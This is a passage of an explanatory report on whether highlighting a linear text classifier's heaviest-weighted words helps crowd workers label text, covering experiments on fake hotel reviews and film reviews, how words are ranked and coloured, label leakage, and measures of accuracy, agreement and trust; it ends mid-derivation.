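# Do the top-weighted words of a linear classifier help crowd workers label text accurately?

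## The question and how an answer is measured

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments, to decide whether hotel reviews were written by real guests or by people who had never stayed there. In one of several versions of the task, each review had ten words highlighted in blue, with the darkest shades marking the words that carried the most weight in a computer program built to separate genuine reviews from fake ones. Workers did not see the program's own verdict. They each judged twenty reviews, for 5 cents per review plus a 40% bonus for every correct answer. Other researchers have shown similar displays to people judging other kinds of text, such as reviews of beers and books.

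The coloured words, known as word highlights, are among the simplest ways to show a person how a text classifier works. The question here is whether they help people label text accurately. Most of the central experiments date from 2016 to 2022. Their results are easy to misread because a display can make workers more accurate without making them better at judging a text.

### Classifiers, explanations and crowd labelling

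A linear classifier is a program that sorts texts by adding up numbers. Each word, or each short run of words (an n-gram), has a number called its weight. To classify a review, the program adds the weights of the words it contains to a fixed starting value and checks whether the total is positive or negative. As an invented example, suppose "my" has a weight of +0.6, "luxury" +0.3 and "bathroom" −0.5, the starting value is zero, and a positive total means the review is labelled "deceptive", or fake. A review containing all three words, and no other word with a weight, scores +0.4 and is labelled "deceptive". A training procedure finds the weights that sort a large set of already labelled texts as well as possible. Lai and Tan used a linear support vector machine, a standard procedure of this kind, on single words with their order ignored. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 87% of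 the reviews in a test set not used in training.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction rather than the whole model. For a linear classifier, it can be built from the words of the review and their weights. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users cannot be expected to understand the reason for it, even if they can inspect every weight. Displays therefore show only a few of the most heavily weighted words. In the hotel task, the blue highlights showed that a word mattered but not which class it favoured, because showing the class could have revealed the hidden label.

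In a crowd labelling task, many workers each label a small batch of texts by choosing from a fixed set of labels. To measure accuracy, researchers also need to know each text's true label. For the hotel reviews, they know it from where each review came from. The 800 genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the 800 deceptive ones on request.

### What highlights should do for the worker

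The most modest hope is that highlighting directs workers' attention. A long review contains a lot of filler, and colour draws the eye to the parts that may matter. The worker then judges the review without further help. Lai and Tan chose graded shades partly because earlier work on visual search found that soft highlighting helps people locate targets.

Their larger hope was that a classifier could teach people new patterns, because a program trained on enough examples can pick up regularities that readers overlook or would find counterintuitive. Deceptive hotel reviews, for instance, tend to be less specific about the hotel's layout and to use less concrete, sensory language. A reader who learned to look for that might get better at the task. But a highlight on its own teaches little. If the word "my" is highlighted, the reader still has to work out why it matters and whether it suggests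 a deceptive or a genuine review.

Highlights might also show when a prediction rests on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the best-known example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but the explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words, which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a coincidence in the training data. A person who sees a prediction based on such words has grounds to reject it. In a labelling task, this would let workers catch the classifier's errors one text at a time.

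Time also matters, since a worker who can go straight to the telling phrases may finish sooner. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists faster decisions among the usual arguments for explanations, along with greater trust and a better sense of when to be sceptical.

Trust leads to conflicting expectations about highlights. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that people will not use a model they do not trust, and they distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. People should trust a classifier more when its reasons are sensible and less when they are foolish. If highlights worked that way, workers would follow the classifier more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, but if highlights simply made the classifier look competent, workers would follow it more often in both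 cases. An average over all texts can look much the same under both effects.

### Accuracy and agreement

Workers may judge better, follow the classifier more often, or say that they trust it, and these are three separate outcomes. Researchers use "trust" in different senses. Lai and Tan use it for the share of texts on which workers followed the classifier's prediction, a measure of behaviour that this report calls agreement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reserve it for an attitude to the whole system that builds up over time, and argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice. A worker in a hurry, for example, may follow a program without trusting it much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and similarly concluded that neither high ratings of trust nor the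 rate of agreement shows whether people follow a system in the right cases.

With two possible labels, the relation between accuracy and agreement is simple arithmetic. Let p be the classifier's accuracy. Let c be the share of its correct labels that the worker also gives, and w the share of its wrong labels that the worker also gives. The worker ends up with the true label in two ways, by agreeing with a correct prediction or by departing from a wrong one. (With only two labels, departing from a wrong one always lands on the right one.) Hence:

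accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

agreement = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Suppose the classifier is right 87% of the time and a worker follows 70% of its predictions, whether they are right or wrong, so that c and w are both 0.70. The worker's accuracy is 0.87 × 0.70 + 0.13 × 0.30, or 64.8%. If something in the display makes the classifier more persuasive, and c and w both rise to 0.80, accuracy becomes 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.20, or 72.2%. The worker gains 7.4 points without getting any better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

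With a classifier that is right half the time, the same change leaves accuracy at 50%, because workers follow one extra wrong label for every extra correct one. In general, raising c and w by the same amount changes accuracy by that amount times (2p − 1). Schoeffer and colleagues derive this slope for people who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

Better judgement, by contrast, raises c and lowers w. If each changes by 10 points, accuracy rises by 10 points, whatever the quality of the classifier.

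| Classifier's accuracy | Change in worker's accuracy if c and w both rise 10 points | Change if c rises 10 points and w falls 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +10 |
| 75% | +5 | +10 |
| 87% | +7.4 | +10 |

With a strong classifier, the two columns are close together and hard to tell apart in an experiment that reports only accuracy. This is the main reason the choice of classifier matters so much when interpreting the results.

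Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker, hypothetical case in which people use a system that is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, they follow half of its recommendations at random and reach 50% accuracy. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong one. Judged by final accuracy alone, the two explanations are equally good.

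A reader can also calculate c and w from the classifier's accuracy, the worker's accuracy and the rate of agreement, even if a study did not report them. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment on explanations, in which the system was right about 67% of the time, participants followed it in 85.9% of cases and their accuracy was 61.5%. By their figures, people followed about 85% of the correct recommendations and about 87% of the wrong ones, so their overrides were, if anything, slightly worse than random.

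### Over-reliance and complementary performance

Over-reliance means following the classifier when it is wrong, and w is its simplest measure. Studies define over-reliance differently, which affects what their numbers mean. Workers sometimes agree with a wrong label by coincidence, because they would have made the same mistake alone. To exclude these cases, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks for a first answer before showing any advice, and counts over-reliance only when that answer differed from the system's and the person then switched to a wrong recommendation. Of the 22 recent studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collect a first answer in this way. But the method may make people cling to their first answer, and in much real work nobody makes an unaided decision beforehand.

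*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. A worker who accepts 80% of the 87% classifier's correct labels and 50% of its wrong ones looks over-reliant. Yet the worker's accuracy is 76.1%, and following the classifier every time would raise it to 87%, so overall this worker follows it too little. Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Highlights that exposed bad reasons should reduce discrimination loss.

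Complementary performance is a more demanding standard, which requires the worker and classifier together to be more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help and found that none met this standard. For example, people predicting others' income category were 65% accurate alone and 73% accurate with the model and its explanations, but the model alone was 75% accurate.

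The standard is harder to meet when p, the classifier's accuracy, is high. To beat the classifier, a worker must correct more of its wrong labels than the number of correct labels he or she changes to wrong ones. Someone who catches half the errors of an 87% classifier gains 6.5 points, but loses the whole gain by overriding more than about 7.5% of its correct labels. With a 60% classifier, the same person could override up to a third of the correct labels and still break even. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose texts on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that the two together had room to improve on either alone. If workers fail to reach complementary performance with a classifier much more accurate than they are, that is weak evidence against highlights, since almost any human involvement would fail there.

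Someone who only wants cheap, accurate labels may not care why workers become more accurate. If workers do better by following a good classifier, the labels are better. But this gain ends where the classifier stops being good, for example on texts unlike those in its training set, and following the classifier doesn't protect against its errors. It also raises the question of why anyone should pay workers instead of using the classifier's labels directly.

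### The comparisons that would settle it

A gain in accuracy alone does not show that workers are judging the text better. An experiment needs several comparisons to show that, and few published experiments include them all.

One comparison is with workers who label the same texts unaided. It shows whether the display helped and supplies a baseline for c and w. On a task where unaided workers guess at random, they will match half of the classifier's wrong labels, but on an easy task they may match very few. A w of 0.4 would therefore be better than the baseline on the first task but could be much worse than the baseline on the second.

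If workers see the predicted label along with the highlights, another group has to see the label without the highlights. A good classifier's label is useful on its own, and without this comparison its effect could be attributed to the highlighted words. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example from outside text labelling. In one of its studies, revealing the AI's prediction improved accuracy, but adding an explanation made participants more confident and no more accurate. Comparing the full display only with unaided work would have shown a gain that could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

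Highlighting may make a prediction look considered, whichever words are highlighted. To control for this, Lai and Tan included a version that showed a predicted label and highlighted randomly chosen words, as many as in the real display. If real highlights do no better than random ones, any benefit does not come from which words are highlighted. This control is easy to add, but unfortunately it is not routine.

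Finally, the results have to be split by whether the classifier was right, with c and w reported separately. The same gain in team accuracy can come from adopting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) also notes. Its experiment shows that a display can lead people to follow advice more without helping them tell whether it is correct. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system. Some participants saw that the system's assessments from the photographs and from the specifications agreed. They followed its advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

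The split between c and w cannot always distinguish learning from blind following. If highlights teach a worker the classifier's patterns, the worker will tend to make the classifier's mistakes as well, so c and w will both rise, just as they would if the worker blindly followed the predicted label. Hiding that label helps, because a worker with no label to follow can gain only by using the words. This safeguard fails if the worker can infer the label from the colours, a problem known as label leakage. Signed highlights, which show by colour which class each word favours, are especially prone to it. If most of the coloured words favour "deceptive", the worker can guess the prediction.

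These comparisons don't cover speed or reported trust, which are measured by timing the workers and giving them a questionnaire. Both can improve while accuracy stays the same.

### Why test linear classifiers at all

Linear models are no longer the strongest text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many of the best classifiers were not interpretable, and they proposed a method called LIME to explain such classifiers' outputs. LIME deletes words from a text at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes. The small model's weights serve as the explanation. Later experiments have also moved beyond linear classifiers. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which again asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, took its highlights from LIME applied to BERT, a neural language model.

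LIME explanations complicate the question of whether highlighted words help people because they are approximations. LIME's inventors warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the underlying model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained. When LIME's highlights fail to help, the cause may be the reader or the approximation. A linear classifier removes that doubt because the weights displayed are the ones it sums to decide the label. However, ten words are only part of that sum, and in a long review many words with small weights can together outweigh them.

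## How the words are chosen and shown

The invented classifier in the previous section added each word's weight once. Most real classifiers multiply the weight by a number that depends on how often the word occurs in the text and, in many cases, how rare it is in other texts. A designer can then rank the words in several ways, and the choice of ranking can change which words are coloured.

### Turning a text into numbers

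A program splits each text into words and counts how often each word appears. The resulting list of counts, called a "bag of words", does not record word order. Most of the counts are zero because the list includes every word in the whole collection, and each text uses only a few of them. According to *Feature extraction*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 10,000 short texts such as emails use about 100,000 different words in total, while a single text uses only 100 to 1,000.

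Settings at this stage limit which words a worker can see highlighted. By default, the scikit-learn counter skips one-letter words, so "I" gets no weight. It also ignores any word that did not occur in the training texts, even one that a human reader might find telling. Many designers also delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "and". Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) did this in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* before asking workers to label book descriptions and film reviews. Deleting stop words could remove useful evidence when the task is to spot fake hotel reviews. In an example review from *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), the words that favour "deceptive" include "I", "my", "be" and "will".

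Raw counts give too much room to common words. The usual correction is tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's count in the text by a rarity factor. If df of the n training texts contain the word, scikit-learn's default factor is:

rarity factor = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1

A word that occurs in every text has a factor of 1, and rarer words have larger factors. With 999 training texts, a word found in 49 of them has a factor of ln(1000/50) + 1, or about 4.0. The program then divides all the numbers for a text by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long texts don't get larger numbers just for being long. Each result is the word's value in that text.

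### Learning the weights

The two common training procedures are logistic regression and the linear support vector machine. Both produce one weight per word and a score:

score = starting value + sum of (weight × value)

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training sets the weights to make the true labels of the training texts as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Training a linear support vector machine instead sets the weights to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible, with a penalty for training texts that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of it.

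With more than two classes, logistic regression learns a separate list of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Schmidt and Biessmann's book task had nine categories, so every word had nine weights. A word's weight therefore depends on which class is chosen. The natural choice is the predicted class, and this choice affects label leakage.

### One review, three rankings

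This invented film review serves as an example: "Not good. Slow plot, slow scenes, slow jokes. Superb finale." Positive weights favour the label "positive", the starting value is zero, and "scenes", "jokes" and "finale" have zero weight. The example omits division by length, which would shrink every value by the same factor and leave the ranking of the words unchanged.

| Word | Count | Rarity factor | Value | Weight | Weight × value |
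|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| superb | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| good | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| not | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| plot | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The last column adds up to −1.2, so the predicted label is "negative", with a probability of 77% under logistic regression. Suppose the display has room for two words (k = 2).

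- Ranking by absolute weight, which ignores plus and minus signs, picks "superb" and "not".
- Ranking by the absolute size of weight × value picks "slow" and "superb".
- Ranking by support for the predicted class, which keeps only words that push towards "negative", picks "slow" and "not".

All three displays explain the same prediction from the same classifier. Ranking by absolute weight misses "slow", which contributed most to the prediction, because its weight is modest and its influence comes from repetition. But this ranking is consistent across reviews. "Superb" outranks "slow" in every review that contains both, so a worker who labels twenty reviews sees the same words repeatedly and may learn them. Lai and Tan ranked words by absolute weight, as did Lai and colleagues when they explained a linear classifier.

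Ranking words by their support for the predicted class shows workers why the classifier predicted "negative" but leaves out the strongest evidence against that prediction. A worker who sees "slow" and "not" isn't shown that the classifier also counted "superb" as evidence for a positive label.

### "Not good"

A bag of words scores "not" and "good" separately, so it misses that "not good" is a criticism. In the table, "good" adds 1.4 and "not" subtracts 1.2, so together they add 0.2 in the film's favour. A signed display would colour "good" as praise. The classifier still labels this review correctly, but only because "slow" counts against the film.

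If the classifier also counts bigrams, "not good" becomes a feature with its own weight. With a value of 4.0 and a weight of −0.6, it contributes −2.4, which brings the phrase's total to −2.2. In practice the designer would retrain the classifier, which would also change the weights of "not" and "good". The display can then colour the whole phrase, but "good" now belongs to two features with opposite signs, so the designer has to decide which colour it gets.

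Bigrams also multiply the number of features, and many of them are rare. An older method avoids this by tagging negated words. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) added "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" became a different word from "good" elsewhere. On 1,400 film reviews, the tag made little difference to accuracy, though leaving it out lowered accuracy slightly on average.

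A strong word may never occur in negated form in the training texts. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* (2013) describes a remedy for this problem in a related type of classifier. For every "good" in a positive text, the training procedure also counts a "not_good" in a negative text, which raised accuracy by about 1%.

Small gains in accuracy could still matter for a display, since a worker who sees "good" highlighted as praise in "not good" has an obvious reason to doubt the classifier. Removing stop words makes this problem worse because many English stop lists contain "not", and without it the classifier can't distinguish "not good" from "good".

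### When a weight misleads

Even without negation, a word with a large weight may not be associated with a class. Suppose a classifier sorts music festival comments by whether they mention the weather, and four kinds of comment are equally common.

| Comment | Count of "hot" | Count of "dog" | "hot" minus "dog" | About the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great band | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Too hot | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
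| Nice hot dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Too hot for a hot dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

With a starting value of −0.5, weights of +1 for "hot" and −1 for "dog" sort every comment correctly. By absolute weight, the two words are equally important. Yet "dog" occurs in half of the weather comments and half of the others, so on its own it carries no information about the weather. Its negative weight cancels the weight of "hot" in comments about food.

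The example adapts one from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, who worried that brain researchers were reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. In their version, one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first's.

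They also built an example in which the useless measurement gets twice the weight of the useful one. The useful measurement alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the true class and the useless one 0.04, but the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. The sign of a weight can be as misleading as its size. A positive weight may be there to cancel something, so it does not prove that the measurement rises with the class. This is a problem for signed highlights, which show the sign as a colour.

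Statisticians call a feature like "dog" a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then gets a weight even though it does not predict the disease by itself.

The top ten can also leave out a pair of words that matters a great deal. If the two words always appear together with the same values, the usual penalty on the squares of the weights splits the weight evenly between them, which can leave both weights too small to make the list.

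Whether a word's weight misleads a worker depends on what the worker uses it for. Highlighting "dog" in "Nice hot dog" helps explain the classifier, because deleting the word changes the prediction to "weather". But workers who have to label texts without seeing the prediction mostly need evidence about the text itself, and the highlight gives them almost none unless they know that "dog" offsets the other words' weight toward "weather".

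### Covariances instead of weights

To remedy this, Haufe and colleagues measure the covariance of each feature with the classifier's output across many texts. The covariance is positive if a word's value tends to be above average when the output is above average, negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions, and zero if neither pattern holds. For a single output, the new importance scores are proportional to these covariances, which can be computed by multiplying the covariance matrix of the features by the weights.

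In the festival example, the covariance with the score is 0.25 for "hot" and 0 for "dog", so the covariance method gives the misleading word no importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for the suppressor in a more general two-feature model.

Schmidt and Biessmann applied the idea to text as follows:

a_k = X^T y_k

Here X is a table with one row for each text in a held-out collection and one column for each word, y_k lists the classifier's predictions for class k on those texts, and X^T is X with its rows and columns swapped. For each word, the formula multiplies the word's value in each text by the prediction for that text and adds up the results. To explain a particular text, Schmidt and Biessmann took each word's total for the predicted class, multiplied it by the word's value in that text, and highlighted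 the three words with the highest products.

The sum is proportional to the covariance only if the average is first subtracted from either the word values or the predictions. Haufe and colleagues assume that it has been. In the festival example, with predictions coded as 1 for weather and 0 otherwise, the formula without this subtraction gives 3 for "hot" and 1 for "dog". The suppressor "dog" gets a nonzero value because it is a fairly common word. After subtraction, "hot" gets 1 and "dog" gets 0.

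Covariances have their own weakness as explanations, because they can highlight words the classifier does not use. If "sunburn" usually appears in comments that contain "hot", its covariance with the output will be high even if its weight is zero. The word is still a good clue for a worker judging the text, but it would mislead someone checking how the classifier makes its predictions.

### LIME

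LIME needs neither weights nor covariances, only the ability to run the classifier again and again. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard software handles a text:

1. Choose at random how many of the text's distinct words to delete, then choose at random which ones. Every copy of a chosen word goes, so deleting "slow" from the film review removes it three times.
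2. Run the classifier on what is left and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Repeat, by default 5,000 times.
4. Give each shortened text a weight that falls as more words disappear. With the default setting, a version of the film review that has lost two of its eight distinct words counts for 0.87, and one that has lost six counts for 0.14.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. Its coefficients are the explanation.

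Ribeiro and colleagues kept the list short by selecting a fixed number of words with the lasso, a fitting method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fitting the model on those words alone. Schmidt and Biessmann used 2,500 shortened texts and added words to the model one at a time until it had three.

Mardaoui and Garreau calculated that when a classifier's output is a weighted sum of tf-idf values, each LIME coefficient is approximately 1.36 × weight × value. The factor is above 1 because deleting some words raises the length-corrected values of the rest. So LIME ranks words in roughly the same order as the last column of the film-review table, and "slow" would come first. The derivation assumes that all shortened texts count equally, but the result also matched simulations with the default setting. The formula can only be a rough guide for logistic regression, because the probability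 is not a linear function of the score.

LIME therefore adds little for a linear classifier, and it is slow. Schmidt and Biessmann needed 0.75 seconds per text for LIME and 0.014 seconds for covariances. LIME also doesn't avoid the problem of correlated words, although Schmidt and Biessmann thought it did because random deletion makes the words in the shortened texts independent of each other. That independence protects the small model that LIME fits, but the classifier being explained has still learned to subtract "dog", and LIME's weights will reflect that.

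Another problem is how to choose the setting that controls how quickly the weight falls in step 4. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do so. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the class at one setting and for it at another, so its colour would change in a display that colours words by sign.

### What the worker sees

Ribeiro and colleagues showed the top-ranked words in a bar chart beside the text and also coloured them inside it, green for Christianity and magenta for atheism. A list or chart makes the words easy to compare. Colouring them inside the text keeps them in context, so a worker can notice the "not" in front of "good".

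The number of words to highlight is a compromise. Lai and Tan highlighted ten per review. Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted three, and to keep that number constant they discarded texts in which a repeated word would have produced more. They would have discarded the invented film review, for example, because it uses "slow" three times.

Some displays highlight words in a single colour instead of shading them by weight. Lai and Tan also tried a version in one shade of blue, and Schmidt and Biessmann used plain yellow. Shading carries more information if people read it correctly, but Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that they often do not. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk each looked at 150 short sentences with randomly assigned shades and rated how important one word had been to the model. Their ratings should have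 depended only on the shade, but they gave lower ratings to short words and were also influenced by sentence length and capital letters.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and capitals using Wikipedia texts. The effect of word length is a problem for fake hotel reviews, because short words such as "I" and "my" are among those workers most need to notice. Bar charts removed this effect in Schuff and colleagues' study, but they show words outside their sentence.

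Charts can also make the words unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, drew standard LIME and similar charts for tf-idf classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The plotting software printed letters in the wrong order and separated letters that should be joined. Text-recognition software read the chart labels with a character error rate of 82% to 98%. A 2026 update to the plotting software fixes the default charts for Arabic and Persian.

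Signed highlights use two colours to show which label each word favours. Lai and colleagues showed words that favour "genuine" in green and words that favour "deceptive" in red, with darker shades for heavier weights, and checked that workers could tell red from green. Without the two colours, it can be hard to guess which label a word favours. For example, "Chicago" favours "deceptive", apparently because people who imagine a hotel stay name the city instead of particular places in it, and few workers would think of that unprompted.

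Finally, a display can hide the predicted label, show it, or show it with a statement of how accurate the classifier is. Lai and colleagues arranged these options in six levels of increasing help. The levels start with no help, move to unsigned and then signed highlights, and end with signed highlights plus the predicted label, a list of written guidelines and a statement that the classifier is about 86% accurate.

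### Label leakage

Hiding the predicted label achieves little if the highlights reveal it. The choice of words alone can reveal it, whatever colours are used. In the film review, highlighting only the words that support the predicted class leaves "slow" and "not". Those two words alone give a score of −5.7 and a 99.7% probability of "negative", whereas the classifier's probability for the whole review is 77%. The highlights therefore also make the prediction look far more certain than it is.

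Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that methods that select features for the predicted class can exaggerate in this way, and they count LIME among the methods at risk. They also describe a worse case, where the method selects words to fit the true outcome. In their hypothetical hospital note, leaving "denies" out of "denies chest pain" makes a patient with a 55% chance of readmission appear to have an 80% chance.

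To fix this, they prefer words that together give probabilities close to those for the full text. "Slow" and "superb" have a combined score of −0.9, which gives a 71% probability of "negative". This is much closer to the full-text probability than the result for "slow" and "not".

Jethani and colleagues also show that highlights based on the predicted label cannot, on average, give an ideal reader more information about the true label than the full text does, because the prediction is computed from that text. But workers are not ideal readers, and on a task where they do little better than chance, it helps them a great deal to infer from the highlights what an 87%-accurate classifier predicted.

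Schmidt and Biessmann's display is open to this kind of leakage. They hid the predicted label but chose which three words to show based on their covariance with the predicted class. For a film review, those words will often be all praise or all complaints.

Colouring words by sign reveals the classifier's prediction more directly. In the "Chicago" review, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green, and the classifier predicts "deceptive", as the red majority suggests. The majority colour can differ from the prediction when a few heavily weighted words outweigh many lightly weighted ones, but the shading helps workers account for this. Lai and colleagues found that adding the predicted label to signed highlights brought no significant gain in accuracy, as one would expect if workers could already infer the label from the colours.

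Unsigned words ranked by absolute weight reveal much less about the prediction. The ranking ignores the predicted class, so words supporting either class can appear, as "superb" and "not" do in the film review, and a single colour doesn't show which class each word supports. How well this hides the prediction depends on the task. Few people know in advance which class "my" supports in a hotel review. But "superb" is obviously positive in any colour, and if most of the highlighted words in a film review are words of praise, a worker can guess the prediction almost as easily as with signed highlights.

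## Experiments on ordinary reading tasks with the predicted label hidden

Most people can tell whether a film review is favourable without any training, but highlights might still draw workers' eyes to the telling words, especially if they are in a hurry. Schmidt and Biessmann tested this in 2019, and at first sight their results strongly support highlighting the words.

### Film reviews and book descriptions

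The researchers ran two tasks on Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers marked IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The 1,024 reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, with 128 for each rating from one to four stars and from seven to ten. In the second, workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on single words. On texts outside their training sets, the classifiers were about 87% accurate for films and 86% for books.

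Nine different workers labelled each text. For each label, the display was chosen at random from three options: plain text, text with three words highlighted by LIME, and text with three words highlighted by the covariance method. Workers saw neither the predicted label nor the classifier. They clicked a start button to reveal the text and start the timer.

| Display | Films: accuracy | Films: time | Books: accuracy | Books: time |
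|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.0% | 8.9 s | 61.7% | 8.7 s |
| LIME words | 81.7% | 7.2 s | 64.5% | 8.1 s |
| Covariance words | 84.5% | 6.7 s | 65.9% | 8.1 s |

Accuracy and speed improved in both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). With covariance words, accuracy on positive film reviews rose from 87.2% to 92.4%. Judging from the overall averages, the gain on negative reviews was larger, from about 69% to 77%. Results on books varied by category. Covariance words raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.9% in one category but only from 40.5% to 42.8% in another, and LIME words lowered it from 85.3% to 83.8% in a third.

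The display varied from label to label, so all three displays covered the same texts, which is a strength of the design. The significance tests are weaker than they look because they assume that every label is an independent observation, although one worker could label many texts. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), who borrowed the design for *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, thought the original statistical analysis was insufficient to establish the conclusions.

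At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a person can read fewer than 40 words in nine seconds. Even the shortest film reviews had around 70, so most workers must have been skimming. The three coloured words may have worked by giving them a strong hint about which part of a review to read.

### The information transfer rate

Accuracy and time can pull in opposite directions, so Schmidt and Biessmann combined them into one number, the information transfer rate:

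rate = I(worker's labels, reference labels) / average time per label

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of labels reduces the uncertainty about the other. Suppose that there are two equally common labels and a worker matches the reference on a share a of the texts, with errors equally frequent in both classes. Then:

I = 1 + a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

A worker transmits 0 bits per text by guessing and 1 bit by always matching the reference label. At 78% accuracy, a worker transmits 0.24 bits per text, or 0.027 bits per second at 8.9 seconds per text. The published rate is slightly higher, at 0.028, because the workers' errors were unevenly split between the two classes.

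The researchers calculated the rate once against the classifier's predictions, which was meant to show how well people intuitively understand the classifier, and once against the true labels, which shows how productive the workers are. The last column below is the first rate divided by the second, their measure of trust.

| Task and display | Rate against predictions (bits/s) | Rate against true labels (bits/s) | Trust coefficient |
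|---|---|---|---|
| Films, no highlights | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.713 |
| Films, LIME words | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| Films, covariance words | 0.072 | 0.060 | 1.215 |
| Books, no highlights | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.946 |
| Books, LIME words | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.956 |
| Books, covariance words | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.959 |

With covariance words highlighted, the rate at which workers provided information about the true labels, measured in bits, rose by 113% on film reviews but only 19% on books. The paper concludes that explanations can more than double productivity. That is correct for film reviews in bits, but the number of correct labels per minute rose by only 45%, from about 5.3 without highlights to 7.6 with them. Bits rise faster because they measure how much better a worker does than guessing. They are the more useful unit if an employer buys several labels per text and takes a vote, since fewer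 labels are needed when workers are more accurate.

In a separate run on books, workers saw randomly chosen words highlighted. Their rate was 4.5% lower than with no highlights, so colour alone did not help. This is a useful control, but there was no such run for film reviews, where the gains were much larger. It also cannot distinguish between the two main explanations of the gains, because random words neither point to good evidence nor reveal the predicted label, and the real highlights may have done either or both.

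### What the trust coefficient measures

Schmidt and Biessmann intended their measure to be high when people accept a classifier's mistakes and low when they are sceptical or slow down over difficult cases. They interpreted its value of 1.215 for covariance words on film reviews as a sign that workers trusted the classifier too much.

The paper states that the coefficient captures the time people spend on a decision as well as their agreement with the classifier. Written out, it does not:

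trust = [I(worker, predictions) / t] / [I(worker, true labels) / t] = I(worker, predictions) / I(worker, true labels)

Both rates use the same labels and the same time t, so t cancels. A worker who takes twice as long but gives the same answers has the same coefficient.

In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) objects that the coefficient from the 2019 experiment measures agreement rather than reliance. Miller suggests hiding both the explanation and the prediction when people decide, and asking them to choose between answering themselves and letting the system answer. The workers in the 2019 experiment had no such choice, and since the classifier was invisible to them, it is hard to see how their labels could show trust in it.

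Miller does accept that a value of 1 stands for perfectly calibrated trust, with higher values indicating too much trust and lower values too little. This reading does not survive a calculation either. With two equally common labels and evenly spread errors, the coefficient is 1 when workers agree with the predictions exactly as often as they agree with the truth. In terms of the share w of the classifier's wrong labels that workers also give:

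accuracy − agreement = (1 − p) × (1 − 2w)

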